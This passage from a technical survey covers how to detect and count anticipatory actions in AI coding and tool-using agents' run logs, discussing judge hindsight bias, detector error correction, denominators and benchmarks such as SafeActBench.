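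Some published labelling schemes discount actions whose products go unused. *FALAT* (2026), a method for tracing the source of a failure, labels a step a "dead end" if neither the later step in question nor the final output uses its output. *DENSE* (2026) instructs a language-model judge to consider whether later events made an earlier action redundant. Both rules make sense for finding faults or shortcuts in a finished run, but either could lead a judge to dismiss a sensible backup that went unused.

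The opposite risk is counting every copied file as a precaution. One reasonable rule is to count a copy only if a later action could have damaged or replaced the original. The backup at step 11 qualifies because publishing overwrites the live page.

### Fixed rules: the 13-symbol encoding

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) gives a detailed example of the first step of the procedure. It encodes 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. Fixed text-matching rules turn each action into one of 13 symbols. The rules use the environment's response as well as the action, so an edit that causes a syntax error gets a different symbol from a clean edit.

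| Symbols | Meaning | Possible sign of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Lb, Lt and a third symbol for searches | Opening a whole file, reading chosen lines, searching | Yes, if a step after the next one uses the information |
| P, Ps, Pi, Pr | A clean edit, an edit with a syntax error, an edit with an import error, a repeated edit to the same file | Rarely, because edits are usually the task itself |
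| Vp, Vf, Ve | A test run that passes, fails or stops with a runtime error | Sometimes, if a run before the edit provides a baseline |
| Vr | A script that reproduces the bug | Yes, if the agent writes it before the edit and reruns it afterwards |
| E | Installing packages or building the project | Yes, if it comes well before the step that needs it |
| G | Other actions, such as changing folder or submitting | Not by itself |

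Vr is the most promising symbol for marking anticipatory actions, since a reproduction script written before the edit can later show whether the edit worked. However, the encoding has no separate symbols for writing the script and running it. The script can also be useful immediately, by confirming that the bug exists.

Instructions are a further problem. The standard prompt for SWE-agent, one of the harnesses in the study, includes an instruction to create and run a script that reproduces the error before editing the code. OpenHands, another harness, has a different prescribed workflow. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the two with the same model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and found more reproduction scripts in SWE-agent runs and more searches in OpenHands runs. The procedure would therefore exclude many Vr actions in SWE-agent runs because they were instructed.

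The encoding also leaves out two things that marking requires. It does not record file names, so the sequence Lb, Lb, P does not show which of the two files helped with the edit. It also has no symbol for saving state, so the backup in the museum run would not stand out.

An investigator cannot make up for the missing links by counting every read before the first edit as preparation, since some of those reads may only help the agent find the bug. Preparation may also come later. Liang and colleagues found that a simple shell-based agent kept reading and searching throughout its runs, between edits and tests, so a read after the first edit may prepare for the second.

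### Language-model judges and hindsight

Fixed rules give the same result every time, and anyone can check them, but they fail on commands that their designer did not foresee. A language-model judge handles unfamiliar commands better. For example, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* used GPT-OSS-120B to identify the commands in each shell call and classify their purpose. However, if the judge can see how the run ended, the outcome may influence how it labels earlier actions.

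*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) measured the size of this effect. The experiment kept the judge and its scoring instructions the same and varied only whether the judge could see what happened after the step it was scoring. When the judge could see what came next, its verdict fell on a later step in 59 of 70 runs, and the average shift was 0.537 of the run's length. In this condition, the judge also favored steps that used or revealed a file from the reference solution. These steps received 90% of its top verdicts but made up only 41.3% of all steps.

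A shift in this direction would hide early preparation, but hindsight can also reveal it. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a judge ranked the actions in a run twice, first given only each action and the history before it, then given the whole run. Actions moved by an average of 3.30 positions between the two rankings. In a household task that involved heating a mug, the judge at first gave low scores to the steps that made the heating possible, then raised them when it was given the whole run, which included the heating.

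The second result also shows why an investigator cannot simply hide the end of the run, which is needed to find the later step that an action prepared for. An investigator could sensibly use fixed rules to search the whole run for links, then show a judge only the run up to the action in question and ask whether that action had an immediate use. Neither study tested this arrangement for marking preparatory actions.

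Fixed rules also have a hindsight problem, which is worse when an agent reads many files early. If later steps use 3 of a project's 20 files, an agent that opens 10 files at random has an 89% chance of opening at least one of the three, so a count of links between early reads and later steps needs a chance baseline. Linking to whole files is also very lenient, because most of a file can be irrelevant to the task. In *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), the lines that mattered for a task made up a median of 4.7% of the file that contained them.

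The usual sign of this error is many products with few later uses. In the museum run, the agent printed 20 source files at step 3 and later used two. *ContextBench* (2026) measures this as *precision*, the share of retrieved material that is relevant, alongside *recall*, the share of relevant material that the agent retrieved. It also notes that agents sometimes look at the relevant code but fail to keep it for the final fix, so high recall does not show that the agent used what it retrieved.

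Precision and recall can move in opposite directions when only the tools change. In *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), giving an agent based on Qwen3Coder-30B a broader search tool raised its recall of helpful files from 40.6% to 45.2% and lowered its precision from 93.8% to 89.1%. Counting links alone might make this look like better preparation. Recording the displayed lines instead of whole files, and reporting precision next to the number of links, would show the difference.

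### Hidden actions and missed file changes

Shell commands cause two further errors. The first can occur when a single call contains several actions. In the 1,270 successful runs that *FACET* (2026) analysed, 15,075 turns contained 39,136 shell commands, or about 2.6 per turn. A rule that assigns one type to each call would probably label step 11 of the museum run as publishing and miss the backup. Signs of this error are a call with several products, or a file that a later step uses but no recorded action created.

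Splitting a call into its commands helps, but you cannot always tell what a command does from its name. `cat` usually displays a file, but it can also create one. The command at step 4 runs a script, so a rule based only on its first word would miss the new file `old.html`, and therefore miss the clear case of an anticipatory action.

*SWE-MILE* (2026) finds reads by analysing the text of shell commands, and finds edits by comparing hashes of the project before and after each call. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, so a changed file almost certainly has a different hash, whatever command changed it.

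The detector's other error is to miss a file change. Thupakula (2026) examined this in *Before the First Edit?*, which looks at systems that are supposed to give an agent guidance before it first edits the source code. The guidance can arrive on time only if the system recognises the first edit.

One of these systems, SI2CA, treats an agent's early turns differently until it has counted three commands that look like writes. It recognises these commands by matching literal pieces of text, called markers. Thupakula applied the markers to 10,240 public runs that had each changed an existing Python file. In 473 of these runs (4.6%), at least one command appeared to write to a file that the run had changed, reported success and matched none of the markers. For example, the markers include `python -c` but not `python3 -c`.

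This does not prove that the markers missed a real change in 473 runs, because the logs contain no snapshot of the files before and after each command, and a command can report success without changing anything. The command also may not have been the run's first write. These runs came from a comparison group that did not use the early-turn strategy, so SI2CA's guidance did not fail in them. The true figure could be higher than 4.6%, because Thupakula searched for only a few kinds of command.

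The evidence is firmer for ten unmarked commands that Thupakula found in the runs that did use the strategy. In each case, the agent read the same file in the same way before and after the command, with no other logged action in between, and the text had changed. All ten commands used `python3 -c`.

A controlled test of 39 actions, 13 in each of three projects, then compared the markers with the actual contents of the files. Hashes correctly identified all 24 actions that changed the source code and all 15 that didn't. Among the 30 shell commands, the markers caught 6 of the 21 that changed the code and wrongly flagged 3 of the 9 that changed nothing. One command reported an error but still changed the file. Thupakula deliberately chose difficult commands, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary runs.

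Thupakula's live runs did not test the problem. In the last group, 15 of 76 runs changed Python source code, and the guidance came before the first change in all 15. But all of those first changes were made with the editing tool, and such changes are the easiest to detect.

Missed writes may be concentrated in runs where something has gone wrong. Thupakula also examined PAUSE, a system that interrupts an agent when it first asks to edit source code and gives it a plan. In one set of 500 runs, PAUSE recorded no interruption in 239, but 136 of those ended with a change to an existing Python file. In 90 of the 136, the editing tool had returned an error before the agent issued a shell command that appeared to write to the same file. Missing these shell writes could lead to undercounting both the agent's edits and its preparations.

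Hashing every file before and after each action would catch most of these changes. Thupakula hashed only Python files, which is reasonable for finding source edits but would miss both `old.html` and the backup in the museum run. Agents often put the products of preparation outside the source code, so an investigator looking for them also has to watch scratch folders, data files and newly created files.

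## Measuring how often they occur

An investigator who has marked the anticipatory actions in a set of logs can calculate their rate as a share of all the agent's actions or as a share of *opportunities*, the points in a run where preparation was possible and would have helped a later step. The two rates can give very different impressions of the same agent.

### Two denominators

Suppose three agents attempt the same 100 tasks, 20 of which include a database migration that could damage the data. Agent A copies the database in every run. Agent B copies it in 18 of the 20 runs with a migration and in 2 of the other 80. Agent C works in fewer steps and copies it in 9 of the 20 runs with a migration and in 1 of the other 80. A copy counts as anticipatory only in the runs with a migration, because nothing endangers the data in the other runs.

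| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total actions | 2,000 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Anticipatory copies | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| Anticipatory copies as a share of actions | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Share of opportunities in which the agent prepared | 100% | 90% | 45% |
| Share of runs without a migration in which the agent still made a copy | 100% | 2.5% | 1.3% |

Preparatory actions make up almost the same share of all actions for each of the three agents. That share depends on how many other actions a run contains and how many tasks include a migration, and neither has much to do with foresight. The share of opportunities taken shows that agent C missed more than half of its chances to prepare.

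Agent A takes every opportunity to prepare, but it copies the database whether or not there is any danger. An agent that looks ahead should prepare when this would help and usually not otherwise, so the investigator needs to measure how often it prepares in each situation. Arghal and colleagues did this in a maze experiment by counting key pickups with and without a door. Even a large difference between the two rates doesn't rule out habit, since agent B might make a copy simply in response to the word "migration".

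The choice of denominator also affects published results. *SWE-Trail* (2026) compared two versions of a coding model trained on different sets of recorded runs. On one benchmark, repeated file reads fell from 16.41 to 14.89 per run between the two versions, a drop of about 9%. But the runs also became shorter, from 84.55 actions to 78.30, so repeated reads fell only from 19.4% of actions to 19.0%. For another measure, checking after the last edit, the paper used only runs that contained an edit, since the behavior could not occur in the others.

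### Defining an opportunity in advance

An investigator who searches finished logs for opportunities to prepare will tend to find the ones where the agent did prepare, because a danger is easier to notice when the agent has made a backup to guard against it. It is therefore better to define these opportunities from the task itself, before any agent attempts it.

For the museum task in the previous section, the definition could have four parts:

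- **Later step:** the agent publishes the new page, which overwrites the live one.
- **Useful preparation:** the agent makes a copy of the live page, by any method.
- **Deadline:** the agent makes the copy before it publishes.
- **Available knowledge:** the agent can find out before the deadline that publishing overwrites the page.

If the agent couldn't have learned about the danger from the task or the project, a missing backup isn't evidence of short-sightedness.

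Some runs will never reach the later step. Suppose 60 of 100 runs publish, and the agent made a copy first in 45 of those. It then made a copy before publishing in 75% of the runs that published, but in only 45% of all runs. The 75% is closer to what the investigator wants to know, but the agent's behaviour determines which runs are counted. An agent that gives up early on difficult tasks could look careful because only its easiest runs remain. Reporting both figures makes this problem visible.

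*ContextBench* shows one way to define opportunities to gather information. For each of its 1,136 tasks, expert developers traced the code that the reference solution depends on. To test whether this code was sufficient, the researchers gave a language model only this code to work from and let it attempt the task several times. If at least one attempt passed the tests, a second developer removed any code that seemed unnecessary. If every attempt failed, other developers selected the code again.

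The resulting list depends on one reference solution and not on any agent's run, so it can't favour the files that a particular agent happened to read. However, a different correct solution might need other files. The list also doesn't show when the agent will need each file, so it can't distinguish reading a file just before editing it from reading it 20 actions earlier.

### Correcting for detector error

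Suppose an investigator chooses 20 tasks from one repository and has an agent attempt each of them four times. Every task ends with a step that needs a particular setting, so each of the 80 attempts gives the agent one opportunity to prepare, by looking up that setting before its first edit. A language-model judge reads the logs and flags preparation in 16 of the 80 attempts, or 20%.

The judge will make mistakes in both directions. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real preparations that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of opportunities without preparation that it correctly leaves unflagged. The investigator can estimate both by labelling a sample of opportunities by hand. If the true rate of preparation is π, the judge should flag

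observed = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

The first term counts the real preparations that it catches, and the second its false alarms. Solving for π gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 16 of 80 opportunities as preparation, the estimated true rate is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.1 / 0.7, or 14.3%. That is about 11.4 real preparations, of which the judge catches about 9.1. The other 6.9 or so flags are false alarms among the 68.6 opportunities without preparation. More than 40% of the flags are therefore wrong, even though the judge is right about 90% of the opportunities without preparation.

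*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with error rates estimated from a labelled calibration set.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the formula becomes unstable when the judge is so poor that sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, this value is 0.1, and one more flagged run would raise the estimate by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 in the example. The paper also notes that reusing error rates across models assumes that the judge behaves the same way on each of them. This is doubtful for agent logs, because a judge may recognise preparation more easily in one agent's style of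 command than in another's.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes further difficulties in a study of judges that look for defects in the work of deployed transaction agents. In one test the judge flagged nothing, so if we assume it raises no false alarms, the formula gives a true rate of zero, however many defects the judge misses. The researchers also had not measured specificity, and they had measured sensitivity per type of defect, while the formula needs it per turn of the conversation. They therefore treat their corrected estimate, three to six times the flagged rate, only as an illustration of scale.

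The mismatch of units could easily occur here too. An investigator who counts opportunities needs the judge's error rates per opportunity, and a test of how well the judge labels single actions doesn't measure those.

### Correcting for coincidence

To estimate how often early reading matches a later need by accident, the investigator can pair each run's early actions with the later need of a different task in the same repository. For example, the judge checks whether the early reading from a run of task 1 includes the setting that task 2 needs. Any match can't be preparation for task 2, because the agent was never given that task.

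Suppose the judge flags 10 of the 80 mismatched pairs, or 12.5%. The formula gives (0.125 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.7, or 3.6%. Subtracting this from 14.3% leaves 10.7 percentage points of preparation that coincidence doesn't explain. This assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on real and mismatched pairs.

*Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) applied a check of this kind to real sessions with coding agents. The study linked an edit to an earlier program run if the edit contained a distinctive name or number that first appeared in that run's output. This was true of 11.6% of edits. When Monperrus paired each session with one from a different project, the share fell to 0.12%.

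The difference is too large to be pure chance, but sessions from different projects share few names anyway. Pairing sessions within the same repository would be a harder check to pass, because their tasks share its main files, common settings and test commands. *REM* (2026) used a milder control. It gave coding agents summaries of earlier runs and measured how much of each summary they went on to use. The agents used 3.4% of an unrelated summary, compared with 45.7% to 52.5% of relevant summaries in prose.

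Pairing within a repository also removes some of the effect of general habits. An agent that always opens the configuration file first will match the needs of other tasks about as often as those of its own. The preparation left after this correction is specific to the task, although a habit that responds to cues in the task could still produce it. The partner tasks need different requirements, or the correction will also remove real preparation.

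### Correcting for repeated runs

The 80 opportunities come from only 20 tasks, and runs of the same task tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case, the 16 flagged runs could be all four runs of four tasks. The investigator would then have learned almost nothing more than by running each task once.

A *bootstrap* can account for this. The investigator draws 20 tasks at random from the original 20, allowing the same task to come up more than once, and keeps all four runs of each task drawn. The investigator then calculates the rate for this new sample, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

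| What the investigator resamples | 95% range for the flagged rate |
|---|---|
| Single runs, as if all 80 were independent | About 11% to 29% |
| Whole tasks, with their four runs | 5% to 40% |

Applying the detector formula to the wider range gives a true rate between 0% and 43%, even if the judge's error rates are known exactly. The formula returns a negative number at the lower end, which the investigator would report as zero. The 14.3% estimate would therefore be compatible with no preparation. Resampling single actions would be worse than resampling single runs, because actions within a run also depend on each other.

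*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a worked example from another field, reports how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The researchers used a judge with 87.1% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity, applied the detector formula, and then resampled whole papers 10,000 times. Their ranges also include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

After correction, comments from two human reviewers agreed in 3.4% of pairs. A judge with a specificity of 97% would flag about 6% of such pairs, and around half of those flags would be false. Preparation may be similarly rare, so the same judge could produce a misleading count of it.

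### Rates from 143,209 coding runs

Badertdinov and Golubev counted agents' actions in 143,209 runs on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of tasks drawn from recent activity in public code repositories. The runs cover 860 Python tasks and a separate set of 111 tasks in five languages. The runs come from 125 configurations built on 117 models, where a configuration includes the model, harness, reasoning effort and sampling settings.

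Their parser uses fixed rules to label each tool call. To audit it, they had six language models label 500 actions from runs they had not used to write the rules. The models did not have access to the parser's labels. A label became the reference if at least five of the six models agreed on it. The parser matched the reference on 82.4% of primary operations, such as searching or editing, and on 96.6% of labels for how the agent read a file. It did worse on the role of the file (77.0%) and on the type of file change, such as creating or deleting (68.8%).

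The lower figures matter for finding preparation because creating a scratch file and editing source code are different types of change. The audit figures also can't be used in the detector formula, which requires the sensitivity and specificity for a single label. Badertdinov and Golubev caution that the six models may share biases and that the audit checked only single actions. It also did not cover the agent's purpose or actions that the parser missed.

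#### Agents with equal success

To find out whether equally successful agents work in the same way, the researchers compared 60 pairs of configurations. Both members of a pair used the same harness, and their success rates differed by no more than one percentage point over at least 50 shared tasks. The comparison used six measures:

- total actions
- the share of actions spent on exploring, searching and reading
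- changes to files other than tests
- test runs
- repeated failures of the same action
- actions after the last productive step

All 60 pairs differed clearly on at least two measures, and 58 differed on at least three. To check how often such differences arise by chance, the researchers split repeated runs of the same configuration into two halves and compared them. The halves differed on at least one measure in 30.5% of the splits and on at least three in 0.8%.

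This is strong evidence that a success rate doesn't tell us much about how an agent behaves. The cause of the differences is less clear, since two agents with the same overall rate may have solved different tasks. The researchers therefore also looked at three tasks that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved in all five runs. On one of these, Opus 5 averaged 67.2 actions, of which 25.4 were exploring or reading, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 11.6 actions, of which 4.6 were. Opus 5 explored and read more than five times as much, but the share of actions was similar, at about 38% for Opus 5 and 40% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

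#### Harness and reasoning effort

The same model can use very different tools in different harnesses. Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with the built-in editing tool in a harness similar to SWE-agent, and 92.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. For reading, the built-in tool's share rose from 5.5% to 90.5%. A detector that recognises built-in tools better than shell commands would find more preparation in Claude Code even if the model prepared equally often in both. The investigator therefore has to measure the detector's errors separately for each harness.

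Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. The researchers compared four levels for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, running each of 110 tasks twice at each level. The table shows the lowest and highest levels.

| Measure | Low effort | Highest effort | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per run | 31.3 | 54.4 | +23.0 (16.5 to 27.8) |
| Exploration and reading actions per run | 14.40 | 27.12 | +12.71 (10.98 to 14.46) |
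| File changes per run | 5.4 | 8.3 | +3.0 (2.3 to 3.6) |
| Test runs per run | 4.7 | 5.4 | +0.7 (−1.8 to 2.3) |
| Runs with an inspection after the last edit | 12.7% | 66.8% | +54.1 points (45.9 to 61.8) |

Exploration and reading account for 55% of the additional actions. Some of these may be preparation, such as reading a test file to extend it later, but the agent may also have needed to search more to find the fault. The choice of denominator matters again, because the number of exploration and reading actions rose by 88%, while their share of all actions rose only from about 46% to 50%.

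The most striking change is in the last row. An inspection here means a command such as `git diff`, which displays what the agent has changed. After the last edit, such a command checks work that the agent has already done. It may catch a mistake before the agent submits its solution, but under the marking rules that immediate use is enough to explain the action, so the change is not evidence of growing foresight.

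None of the study's categories measures preparation. The parser's ten operation types include reading, changing files, running tests and building packages, and any of these could prepare for a later step. But the parser doesn't link an action to the later steps that use its result, so it can't identify a payoff step or measure the lead. In the museum run, it would probably record the saved copy of the old page as a file change or as "other".

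To test whether each configuration behaved consistently, the researchers summarised its behaviour in eight measures on one half of the repositories and looked for the closest match on the other half. The closest match was the same configuration 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance. Differences in the tasks each configuration attempted may have raised this figure, but agents apparently have working styles that carry over between projects. An agent may therefore read widely or test often whatever the task requires, which makes it even more necessary to measure how often it does so when preparation would be useless.

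### The nearest published counts

No one appears to have published a count of anticipatory actions, and existing classification schemes are poorly suited to producing one. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the actions behind 7,581 real code contributions into eight types, such as shell command, read and edit. These types describe an action's form, not its purpose.

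*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much finer scheme with 120 detailed categories. The planning categories include breaking a task into parts and switching to a fallback strategy. The closest category to preparation is storing intermediate results, listed under memory, but the label doesn't record whether a later step needs them. Adding a category for preparation might not be enough, because people who applied the scheme to agent logs agreed on 85.9% of labels at the broadest level but only 29.7% at the most detailed.

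Monperrus's count comes closest to measuring early actions with later uses. It covers 24,957 edits to code and data files from 7,929 sessions, all by agents working for one developer. An edit is linked to an earlier program run only if it copies a name or number from the result, so the 11.6% figure misses edits that respond to a result without repeating any of it. But the count also includes edits made immediately after the run, and it doesn't report how far ahead of each edit the run came. Because it starts from edits that used earlier information, it can't measure how often an agent could have gathered something useful but didn't.

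Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a better denominator in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. They took publicly released runs of six models on the same 500 tasks and recorded whether the model wrote a new test file in each run. GPT-5.2 did so in 2.4% of tasks and MiniMax M2 in 98.6%, although GPT-5.2 solved more tasks (71.8% compared with 61.0%). Since every model faced the same tasks, differences in opportunity can't explain the gap in test writing.

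But these rates don't show that the agents prepared. The models other than GPT-5.2 wrote their first test file, on average, between 28% and 55% of the way through a run, but Chen and colleagues don't report whether this came before the fix. Their detector also recognised only files with conventional test names. It would miss a script called `reproduce.py`, or a check that the agent typed directly into the Python interpreter, so GPT-5.2 may have tested more than its rate suggests.

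For four of the models, Chen and colleagues also changed the prompt to encourage or discourage writing new test files. The agents started or stopped writing them as requested in 36.8% to 93.2% of tasks, depending on the model, while the number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500. A high rate of test writing may therefore be due to a sentence in the prompt, and the original prompt already recommended testing edge cases.

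*ContextBench* has the advantage of fixing the opportunities in advance, using lists of files made by experts. On a subset of 500 tasks, five agents that used GPT-5 opened between 61% and 73% of the listed files. The lists can replace a guess about which information an agent needed, but these percentages don't measure preparation, because they include any file the agent opened, even if it used the file in its very next action.

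An investigator could combine these methods by taking the needed files from *ContextBench*, linking each early reading to a later edit as Monperrus did, and recording how far the reading preceded the edit. This would give the rate per opportunity at which agents gather information in advance, but like the counts above, it would leave out backups and other saved state.

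## Information gathered before an action depends on it

An agent may need to find out whether a customer is entitled to a refund before issuing one. Before any agent attempts the task, researchers can list the facts that the action depends on. They can then check whether the agent looked up those facts before acting.

It also matters how early the agent looked, because a look-up with a lead of zero is only weak evidence of lookahead. The three studies below do not report leads, but their designs indicate roughly how long the leads could be.

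### Acting before the evidence is complete

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built SafeActBench, a set of 656 simulated tasks in areas such as customer service, finance, healthcare and smart-home control. Except in 86 tasks that require only a judgement, the agent has tools for looking up information and tools for taking *consequential actions*, which change something in the simulated world. Each task has a list of facts that the agent must establish before it acts, but the agent doesn't see the list.

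Their main example is a customer who asks for a refund of a duplicate charge, C2. The agent must establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it is currently eligible for a refund, and that it has the requested amount. The benchmark's *Evidence Ledger* records each fact that the agent has established, along with the tool call that produced it and the charge it describes. An invented run shows why the last detail matters:

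| Step | What the Evidence Ledger records | Lead to the refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read charge C1, which is for $49.99 | The amount of C1, and nothing about C2 | – |
| 2. Read a billing report that lists C2 as a duplicate | C2 is a duplicate | 1 |
| 3. Check whether C2 is eligible for a refund | C2 is eligible | 0 |
| 4. Refund $49.99 for C2 | The refund lacks support, because the agent never established the amount of C2 | – |

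The refund may go through for the correct amount, and a test that looked only at the final state would pass it. Lin and colleagues count an action *a* as supported only if the agent established every required fact before taking it:

Supported(*a*) ⇔ for every *r* in *R*(*a*), the agent established *r* before *a*,

where *R*(*a*) is the list of facts that *a* requires. This is strict, since a person might reasonably infer the amount from the fact that the charges are duplicates. However, the verdicts seem to match human judgement fairly well. A program applies the rule without a language-model judge, and when members of the research team reviewed 300 recorded actions, they disagreed with the program on only five.

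The simplest test of whether agents gather information before acting uses the 131 tasks that require exactly one consequential action. The researchers ran five models on these tasks, each in its usual harness and in a shared one, with three runs per task. The table covers the runs in which the agent tried to act and gives the share in which it acted before completing the required look-ups.

| Model | Usual harness | Shared harness |
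|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.8% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.8% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.9% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.3% | 37.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 46.3% |

Every configuration therefore acted too early in more than a third of its attempts. The agents had more trouble collecting the evidence than using it, since nine of the ten configurations got the action right at least 93% of the time when they completed the look-ups first.

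The measure is all-or-nothing, so an agent that established five of six facts counts the same as one that established none. It also leaves out runs in which the agent never tried to act, which affects the comparison between harnesses. GLM-5.2 failed about as often in the shared harness as in its usual one, but it acted too early in fewer runs (29% of all runs, compared with 66%) and took no action in more of them (37%, compared with 1%). The lower rate of early action therefore doesn't show that it was more careful in the shared harness.

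The leads in these tasks can be fairly long. A typical task requires six look-ups, so an agent that makes them one after another and then acts would have leads of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. However, the measure requires only that each look-up come before the action, so an agent would score the same if it moved a check from five actions before the refund to immediately before it. A long lead may also just reflect how many facts the agent has to look up.

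Failures are therefore more informative than successes. An agent can complete the look-ups by following a routine, without considering the refund, but one that skips a required look-up has missed even the last and easiest chance to check.

### Acting when a record is missing

If an agent looks up a record because a later decision depends on it, the result should affect that decision. An agent that calls the same tool out of routine might go ahead whatever comes back. Lin and colleagues tested how much the result matters by making one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the single-action tasks. They used only three of the ten configurations: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in its usual harness.

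Withholding the record lowered the rate of action by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, but the agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of completed runs, depending on the configuration. In a separate test on 22 of the tasks, the researchers changed a record so that it contradicted a condition for acting, which lowered the rate by 54.5 to 70.0 points.

In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted despite the missing record, it also called the tool that would normally have returned the record. The agents seem to have made this call out of routine and then acted without using the result.

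The data do not fully support that reading. The count covers whole runs and whole tools, and the researchers caution that it does not establish that the agent asked for the missing record, or that it had seen the record was missing before it acted. The agent may have used the tool to fetch something else, or may have called it after the action.

There is also some evidence that the agents were not just following a fixed routine. When the record was missing, the average number of calls to the affected tool rose from 1.12 to 2.57 per run for DeepSeek, from 1.14 to 1.74 for GLM and from 1.30 to 2.26 for Qwen. An agent that made one call out of habit and ignored the result would not call again. Repeating a failed query can also be a habit, but it is at least a response to the result.

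The researchers then kept the record missing and varied the other information the agent received. In one version, a system message included a warning that missing evidence does not imply safety. In another, the agent received the relevant tool responses as a package. In a third, the requester claimed that somebody had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory.

| Condition | DeepSeek: runs with an action, of 43 | GLM: runs with an action, of 43 | Qwen: runs with an action, of 43 |
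|---|---|---|---|
| Record missing | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Record missing, general warning | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Record missing, evidence presented as a package | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Record missing, requester claims it was checked | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The requester's assurance discouraged the agents from acting, and did so much more than the general warning. The assurance may have drawn their attention to the particular record that was missing, whereas the warning left them to discover the gap. Training may also have taught the models to distrust people who say that a check is unnecessary. Under either explanation, the agents could treat the missing record as a reason not to act, but often did not do so unless prompted.

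When the researchers added irrelevant records to the package, the agents made about one more look-up per run, but there was no clear change in how often they acted. The extra reading did not make them more cautious, though measuring preparation by the number of look-ups would have shown an increase.

These experiments changed the answer to a query, but the agents still needed that answer later, so the experiments test whether agents use what they retrieve. Experiments that remove the later need for the answer test more directly whether agents make the query out of habit.

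### Looking at the state before changing it

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a program can check every action exactly. A formal model defines each task's possible states and the preconditions of every action, but the agent receives only a description in ordinary language.

In one task, two servers share some web traffic, and the agent has to move all the traffic to the first server and switch off the second. The program rejects any attempt to switch off a server that still carries traffic. The shortest solution has four actions, and the switch-off comes last.

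The benchmark has 50 tasks in five areas, and 40 of the tasks have a solution. Each model attempted the tasks in two ways. In the first, it wrote out the whole sequence of actions in advance, and the program then checked the sequence. In the second, it chose one tool call at a time and could look at the current state at any point. An action with an unmet precondition ended the run.

To measure how often agents looked before acting, the researchers defined an *inspection rate*:

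inspection rate = state-changing actions preceded by a fresh look at the state / all state-changing actions.

A look is fresh if the agent has not changed the state since. In one run on the server task, GPT-4o looked at the state once and then took the four correct actions. Only the first action followed a fresh look, so the inspection rate was 25%.

The rate counts only information gathered immediately or almost immediately before the action that depends on it, because no other state-changing action can come between them. Even a rate of 100% would therefore be little evidence of lookahead.

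A low inspection rate also doesn't show that lookahead is absent. These simulated worlds contain no hidden facts or chance events, so an agent could read the initial state, plan everything and carry out the plan without looking again. GPT-4o did something like this in the server task. Before its first action, it wrote that moving the traffic would let it switch off the second server, and it used what it had learned from its one look in later actions too. A perfect planner that looked once before carrying out the benchmark's longest solution, which has 63 actions, would have an inspection rate of 1.6%.

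Across all the step-by-step runs, only 7.3% of actions followed a fresh look at the current state. Agents averaged 5.8 actions and half a look per run, and in 58% of the runs with at least one action, they never looked. They did not track the state accurately enough to skip these looks, and unmet preconditions ended about two-thirds of the runs on solvable tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues say that looking at the state would have exposed the problem in most of the failures.

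The models also did better when they planned in advance:

| Model | Whole plan in advance, plain prompt | Whole plan in advance, best prompt | Step by step, best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |

Planning in advance did better than working step by step for all four models, even in the more cautious comparison, where the plain planning prompt asked for no written reasoning and the step-by-step agents wrote some before every tool call. GPT-4o had the most striking difference, 77.5% against 40.0%, but the 77.5% came from a prompt that asked it to reason before writing its plan.

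The step-by-step tasks were not inherently harder. The researchers prove that an agent acting step by step can always match a planner that uses the same model. It can read the full task description in four calls, write a complete plan in its reasoning, and carry it out one action at a time. The call limit was high enough for this, even if the agent also checked the state before every action of the shortest solution.

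Infrequent checks of the state can't fully explain the difference, since a model that plans in advance can't check the state at all. The researchers think it more likely that the step-by-step agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan. This would be a failure of lookahead, and it would mean that the same model looks further ahead when the task format requires it to write down the later steps. The study did not test this explanation directly.

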